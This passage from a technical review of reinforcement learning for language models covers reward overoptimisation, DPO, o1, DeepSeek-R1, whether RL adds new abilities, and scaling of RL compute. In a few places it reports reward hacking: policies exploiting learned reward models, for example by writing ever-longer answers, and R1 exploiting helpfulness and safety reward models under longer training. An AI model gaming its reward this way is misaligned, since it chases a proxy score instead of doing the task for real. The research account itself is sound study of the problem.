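R is the gain in gold score and d is the policy's distance from its starting point. The constant α reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and β (unrelated to the β in the drift penalty) reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The predicted gain falls back to zero at e × d*, about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

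Answer length illustrates the cause. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. RL then trains the policy to write answers far longer than any the labellers saw, and at those lengths the rule fails. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its gold score fell. But a larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. The drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. More comparisons also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for the amount of data. Developers therefore can't use their formula to predict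 how much further RL can go with a given number of extra labels.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the gain. At the distance where the gain peaks with one round, four rounds would raise it from βd* to about 2.4βd*. Each round needs new human judgements, so the useful amount of RL under RLHF depended on the supply of feedback as well as on computing power. This largely explains why RL remained a small addition to pretraining.

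The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. Its gold model was correct by definition, but real labellers can prefer an answer that only looks good.

### Direct Preference Optimization

In 2023, a group at Stanford University questioned whether learning from preferences needed RL at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy directly on comparisons while pursuing the same objective as RLHF. The method, DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against drift is:

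$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This policy takes each response's probability under the starting model, π_0, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why the formula seems useless in practice. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

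$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h(y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here h uses the policy being trained in place of π_r. Minimising the loss makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. The largest changes come from pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A developer needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate text during training.

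With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's Reddit summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for much larger ones.

Dropping RL also didn't remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve fits DPO and related methods well, even though they don't train a separate reward model.

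### When checking is easier than producing

DPO raises the question of why RLHF trains a separate reward model. That model learns only from the human comparisons, and the responses the policy generates contain no new human judgements, so using a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions. In practice, RLHF with a reward model usually gives better results.

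Their experiments isolated the difference by starting both versions from the same SFT model, using the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries and minimising the same DPO loss. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The online version won by a fairly steady 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human data.

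Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. The benefit did not seem to come simply from having more training examples, since adding prompts to nearly triple the data barely changed the result. The remaining explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a grader only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. The comparisons may be enough to teach the simple grader but not the complicated policy. RL then searches for a policy that does well under that grader. Swamy and colleagues write in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 that this takes less data than searching among all policies.

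This explanation predicts that the online advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than producing, and they tested that in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging one. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. A grader has to know the reference to apply this measure, and anything that knows the reference can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

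These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. However, they covered only summarisation with fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out that other factors contributed. The results support grading a model's own attempts with a separate grader, which is the part of RL that DPO leaves out. They don't favour PPO or any other RL algorithm, since both versions used the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger for agents, whose tasks require longer plans, but didn't test this.

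### o1 and rewards that a program can check

Mathematics problems with known answers are an extreme case of the same gap. Solving one may take pages of reasoning, but checking the result takes one comparison. The check also doesn't depend on a learned model of human preferences, so a policy can't raise its score by sounding convincing.

According to Lambert, verifiable rewards first appeared in published post-training recipes in 2024. That September, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Two charts in OpenAI's announcement, reproduced by Lambert, show that accuracy rose with the compute used for training and with the compute used to think about each question.

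The first chart was the important one for the future of RL because it showed that more training was still improving results. With a learned reward, further optimisation eventually made models worse. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a detailed account of its own method.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT. The company suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because they often leave out the steps in which a person reflects on and checks the work.

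DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and using the required format. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran code against tests. The reward did not favor any particular way of reasoning. DeepSeek trained the model using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

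R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human contestants. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. It suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

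Some of the late improvement came from allowing longer responses. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

A year earlier, GRPO had raised the MATH score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by only about five points. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-Zero could also write far longer answers. Its learning curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the base model, the longer answers or the amount of RL.

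Even without SFT, the model had already seen worked solutions, because its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek itself says that this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which RL can select the good ones. A long dispute followed over whether RL did more than select.

### From R1-Zero to R1

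R1-Zero's output was hard to read. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built the second model, R1, from the same base model in four stages. The table gives *DeepSeek-R1*'s results for three tests: AIME; IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions; and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses to open-ended requests with another model's.

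| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1: SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Stage 2: RL, mainly on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Stage 3: SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Stage 4: RL with checkable and learned rewards | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

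The first of R1's two RL stages raised its AIME score by 15 points but barely affected instruction following. The second added little in mathematics but greatly improved responses to open-ended requests. After all four training stages, R1 was less than two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, so most of the extra work went into making the model pleasant and broadly useful.

DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, and longer training again led the model to exploit them. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, whereas R1-Zero had trained on verifiable rewards for 10,400 steps. The limit that Gao and colleagues had measured remained, but verifiable rewards made it much less restrictive for a large class of problems.

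R1 was a reasoning model and not yet much of an agent. It couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model.

### Passing R1's reasoning on to smaller models

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models by distillation, using reasoning that its large models had produced. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these smaller models reasoned well and outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions.

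This doesn't make RL dispensable, because the teacher's skill came from RL on a much larger base model. Distillation only passed that skill on.

The base model mattered as well. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that RL can unlock it given hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. If so, there is less potential for RL to unlock in a weak base model.

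## The dispute over whether RL adds new abilities, 2025 to 2026

If RL can only make a model more reliable at what it could already do after pretraining, then pretraining limits what the two-stage recipe can achieve, and further progress would eventually require a better base model. But more RL could extend that limit if it can also teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach. From April 2025, researchers tried to settle the question by letting base models attempt each problem hundreds of times.

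### Measuring what a model can do at all

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, pass@k comes closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

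RL can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems given 256 attempts at each, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at 14 attempts per problem.

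### Base models that overtook their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared publicly available RL-trained models with the same models before RL. For mathematics, the starting models were mainly Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and questions about images, the starting models had already had some post-training. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

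To see how the change develops, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
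| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy kept rising on the training problems but barely improved on new ones, while coverage of both fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

The researchers also listed which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

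Yue and colleagues suggest that starting from a pretrained model both makes RL possible and limits it. The policy mostly samples responses that were already likely under its base model. Responses far from these are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the policy back towards the likely ones. Distillation can escape this limit because its examples come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had clearly better coverage than its base model. The researchers presented their result as a limit of current methods, and thought that better exploration or multi-turn training might overcome it.

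### Tracing answers back to the pretraining data

Qwen's developers have not disclosed all of its pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell where a solution came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on open datasets. Three of the datasets contained solved mathematics problems, two in different styles of code and one in prose, so the format of an answer showed which dataset the model was imitating.

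During RL on school-level word problems, the models quickly settled on one format, and their accuracy rose fastest as they did so. In one run, a small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another. After RL, it wrote nearly all of them in the second format, which was usually more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the pretraining data in the first format, the model settled on that format instead, even though it was less accurate, and performed worse than in the earlier run.

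This is direct evidence that RL amplifies patterns from pretraining, and that it can amplify the wrong one. Pass@64 also declined towards the end of training in the run with all three datasets. But RL also improved a model that had seen only one format, so it did more than select a format. The 1-billion-parameter models favoured prose while the smaller ones favoured code, so small models may not show which patterns RL will amplify in large ones.

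### Gains from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that RL with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points, and that RL with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

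Memorisation is one explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers. Another explanation is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update, which may favour responses the model was already likely to give. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines how clipping changes the variety of a model's outputs, and argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

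Memorisation can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One version came from early in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. Its initial accuracy was 13.5%. Training it on its own stored answers with random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, and the best run reached 57%.

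In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The questions and rewards contained no mathematics to learn, so these runs must have brought out skills the model already had.

These findings weaken claims that RL taught a model something when the evidence is a Qwen2.5 model's score on an older benchmark. But even on MATH-500, correct rewards raised scores by almost 8 points more than random ones did, so the findings don't show that correct rewards are useless.

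### The problem of lucky guesses

The other side's main evidence also has a weakness, because lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Sixteen random guesses on a four-option question have a 99% chance of including the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that gives many different answers benefits more from this than an RL-trained model that keeps repeating one.

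*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The base model answered 36.7% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per question, it got at least one correct answer on 100% of them, compared with 97.5% for the RL-trained version. This is poor evidence that the base model could truly solve more of the problems, because a model can guess the right option over that many attempts. The paper also cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change such comparisons.

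Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school-level questions it rarely answered correctly. The RL-trained model did so for 23 of the 25 that it rarely answered correctly. On hard AIME problems, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Programming is a stronger check, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and the base models overtook the RL-trained ones there too. Guessing inflates scores at large k, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

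### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that earlier studies had tested RL on tasks where models had little left to learn. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and used RL to train the model on problems that apply two functions in turn. For example, removing the vowels from "planet" and reversing the result gives "tnlp". The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

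Accuracy on problems with three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and with four functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had only practised with two. Both the training problems and the method mattered:

- RL on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more.
- Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns by SFT from its own correct answers, never got above 2.6% on three-function problems, even though it used the same two-function training problems.

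The RL-trained model's lead on hard problems also grew with more attempts. On problems with five functions, it led the starting model by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. On easier problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve, the RL-trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% without any RL on the game. The transfer failed completely if the model had not already learned the basics of Countdown.

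Other studies agree that RL needs such ingredients but disagree about what else it needs. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt, and RL generalised only if the model had already learned to use each kind separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely taught models to combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute that failure to the lack of training problems that required combining skills.

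*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. In its experiments, RL on chains of three to five subproblems brought no improvement unless the earlier SFT had included some chains of two. The difficulty of the first RL problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-step problems, which their model sometimes solved, whereas a model that starts with longer chains may never receive a reward.

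Larger models benefit from combined problems as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. These are average scores, so they don't show that the base models could never solve such chains.

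*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough. For agents, it therefore recommends training on whole workflows, where one tool's output determines the next step, and not only on isolated tool calls.

### Problems the starting model never solved

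In the most dramatic case, RL took a model from no successes to nearly perfect accuracy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions. Before RL, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

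Ordinary RL failed because every rollout earned zero reward, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. They then rewarded only complete solutions. Little changed for about 450 steps, until the model found the strategy the puzzles required and its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

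Failing 128 times doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a puzzle, but 12,800 failures across the whole set imply an average success rate below roughly one in 4,000. Going from there to near-perfect accuracy is a large practical change, whether or not the base model had some tiny chance of succeeding. However, in programming problems about bouncing balls, RL-trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

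*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reported that prolonged RL can also expand what a model can solve. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains came on puzzles built from letters arranged in two dimensions, which the base model did badly on. This fits the results with string functions, where RL helped most on problems the starting model rarely solved.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied how such gains arise. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew its training data and could check every step it took. RL first made the individual steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts and reuse them on other problems. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Qwen3-4B behaved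 similarly when simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

### Transfer and coverage in October 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested both sides' claims with the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the already post-trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. A second version of the Qwen model also trained on 5,000 programming problems. The table shows scores before and after RL.

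| Model and RL data | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, mathematics and code | CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
| Qwen, mathematics | BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, mathematics | BoxNet (planning) | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

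The AIME rows are much weaker evidence than they look, because each change in coverage comes from two of 30 problems. The Qwen model "lost" two 2024 problems after RL, but the base model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. A statistical test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so chance could easily explain both changes. The BoxNet results are more convincing. On one problem about moving three boxes in the right order, Gemma failed all 1,024 times before RL and succeeded 749 times after it.

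Transfer to other subjects was just as mixed. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's score on another planning test from 54.3% to 66.1% but lowered its tool-use score from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case, the model made the correct tool call but spoiled its response by inventing further exchanges and repeating the call. Training Gemma on the same problems lowered its planning score and raised its tool-use score. SFT on mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model hurt Gemma more, lowering its scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

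To find out whether RL had introduced new approaches, the researchers used another language model to classify the approach in each solution. On 240 questions with 16 responses each, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used an approach missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those approaches may not be new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time.

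Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a policy chooses strategies it already has. Neither a rise nor a fall in pass@1024 is therefore enough to show whether RL can create new strategies.

### Which claims survive

The Manufactoria result shows that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can practically do, which refutes the claim that it never can. The chess study by Shen and colleagues in July 2026 found both amplification and new solutions. But when a base model can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts, RL mainly makes its successes more frequent, sometimes while reducing coverage. Yue and colleagues showed this in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

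The clearest evidence that RL adds new abilities comes from experiments on artificial tasks with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of these experiments used a leading commercial model, and most of the RL runs lasted hundreds of steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400. They show what RL can do under suitable conditions, but not how much of the progress in the best agents comes from it.

Pretraining still limits what RL can achieve, though an ordinary test of the base model doesn't reveal the limit. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one version and 55% from the other.

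The distinction between reliability and ability also matters less for agents. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that figure to 99%, the agent will finish 37% of the time, even though it hasn't learned to perform any new steps.

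## How performance grows with RL compute, 2025 to 2026

A developer deciding whether to use ten times as much RL compute needs some idea of how much performance will improve. In pretraining, small runs predict the results of larger ones fairly well, because the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. For RL on language models, researchers had little basis for such predictions until late 2025. They have since fitted curves to many RL runs, mostly on mathematics problems. All the curves show diminishing returns, but how quickly returns diminish depends on the training recipe, the model's size and the quality of its pretraining.

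### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 other problems from the same collection, 16 times each, and the researchers recorded the share of successful attempts. They then fitted this curve:

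$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the success rate before RL. A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and almost 60% after 1,000,000. The first tenfold increase past the midpoint adds 16 percentage points and the next adds 3. With B = 2, the model would reach almost 60% after 100,000 GPU-hours.

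The largest test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed the prediction closely. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, and its predictions remained accurate through 45,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and a developer can change all three. A run that flattens out at 60% is therefore weak evidence about the limits of RL in general.

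### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of a standard recipe at a time and combined the best choices into ScaleRL, which reached a ceiling of 0.61.

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
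| Longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling; beats the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Generating and training at the same time | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
| A different way of normalising advantages | Almost no change |

The precision result arises because RL systems usually generate rollouts with one piece of software and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort it. The loss functions differ in how they handle extreme ratios. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, can ignore a token whose probability has moved too far, while CISPO keeps every token but caps its weight.

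The division between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. When the researchers undid the choices in the finished ScaleRL recipe one at a time, most versions of the 8-billion-parameter model reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even undoing the precision fix made little difference to that model, though the fix still helped Llama 4 Scout. The fix seems to matter most when nothing else in the recipe protects training from the same errors. The ceilings of three identical ScaleRL runs also varied by about 0.02 either way, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be noise.

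Short trials can make the worse training recipe look better. Small batches and short responses both performed better early on but then fell behind, so a laboratory that tested them with little compute would have chosen the settings with the lower maximum performance.

### Ord's exchange rate between RL and thinking time

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated that RL compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to reason about each question.

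He got this from the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which both cover roughly a hundredfold range of compute on a logarithmic axis. Over that range, more inference compute raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so a 60-point gain takes about four tenfold increases in compute instead of two. A later chart of o1 and o3 shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. More precisely, a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times as much RL compute on the first RL chart and about 7,000 times as much on the later one, so 10,000 is a generous rounding.

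Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on two other benchmarks. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL.

RL compares even less favourably with pretraining. OpenAI increased pretraining compute about 100-fold for each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord combined his own estimate with older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute, and concluded that RL compute would need to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one such step.

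Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small share of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading companies were not far behind. In November 2025, he forecast that a further 10 or 100 times as much RL might bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, and that scaling RL beyond that would require large increases in total training compute.

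### Bits per rollout

Ord's proposed explanation is that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he updates LeCun's count of bits for language models. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. A model near the end of pretraining can already predict most of that information, so it learns perhaps 3 bits per token. A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit for the whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for an agent task of a million tokens.

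Most rollouts carry less than 1 bit. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in a result is:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward provides, on average, 1 bit of information per sample when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100 tries, and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in 1,000. The blog post *Bits per sample* splits information per unit of compute into two factors, samples per unit of compute and bits per sample, and argues that both are low for most of RL training.

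These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn from a result, and the essay warns against relying on them too heavily. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information, and some bits are far more useful than others, as with LeCun's count.

RL's low information per unit of compute also can't fully explain the shallow slope Ord measured. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis but stay just as steep. The slope falls only if each unit of compute yields less information as training goes on. This can happen when responses get longer, as they did during the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If response length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then produces only ten times as many rollouts,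 which would halve the slope.

The essay suggests that RL has worked so well anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. If so, models that rely more on RL should improve mainly on the kinds of task their developers chose, with fewer unexpected gains on others. The mixed transfer results from October 2026 are compatible with this, though they came from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

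### Replies, and the models of 2026

The main published reply to Ord is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that RL improves performance largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure because Ord measured slopes from a few points on charts that mostly lacked numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. On comparable tests, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small share of training costs.

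Epoch AI adds that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, to about a third of what it had been eight months earlier. Part of the drop may reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use. The drop is also compatible with Ord's claim about the frontier, because the first model to reach a new level can still be expensive to run.

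A more basic problem is that some tasks have no exchange rate between RL and inference compute. Epoch AI notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking.

Ord's forecast that RL would stop being a small addition to training costs fits SemiAnalysis's estimates for the models of 2026. He also wrote that pretraining had stalled and that the industry might be losing its ability to turn compute into intelligence, but OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. This improvement in pretraining makes the rest of his forecast hard to judge, because better base models could have produced gains that look like returns to RL. Testing it properly would require the RL training curve of a 2026 model, with the amount of compute shown.

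### Why fast growth had to slow down

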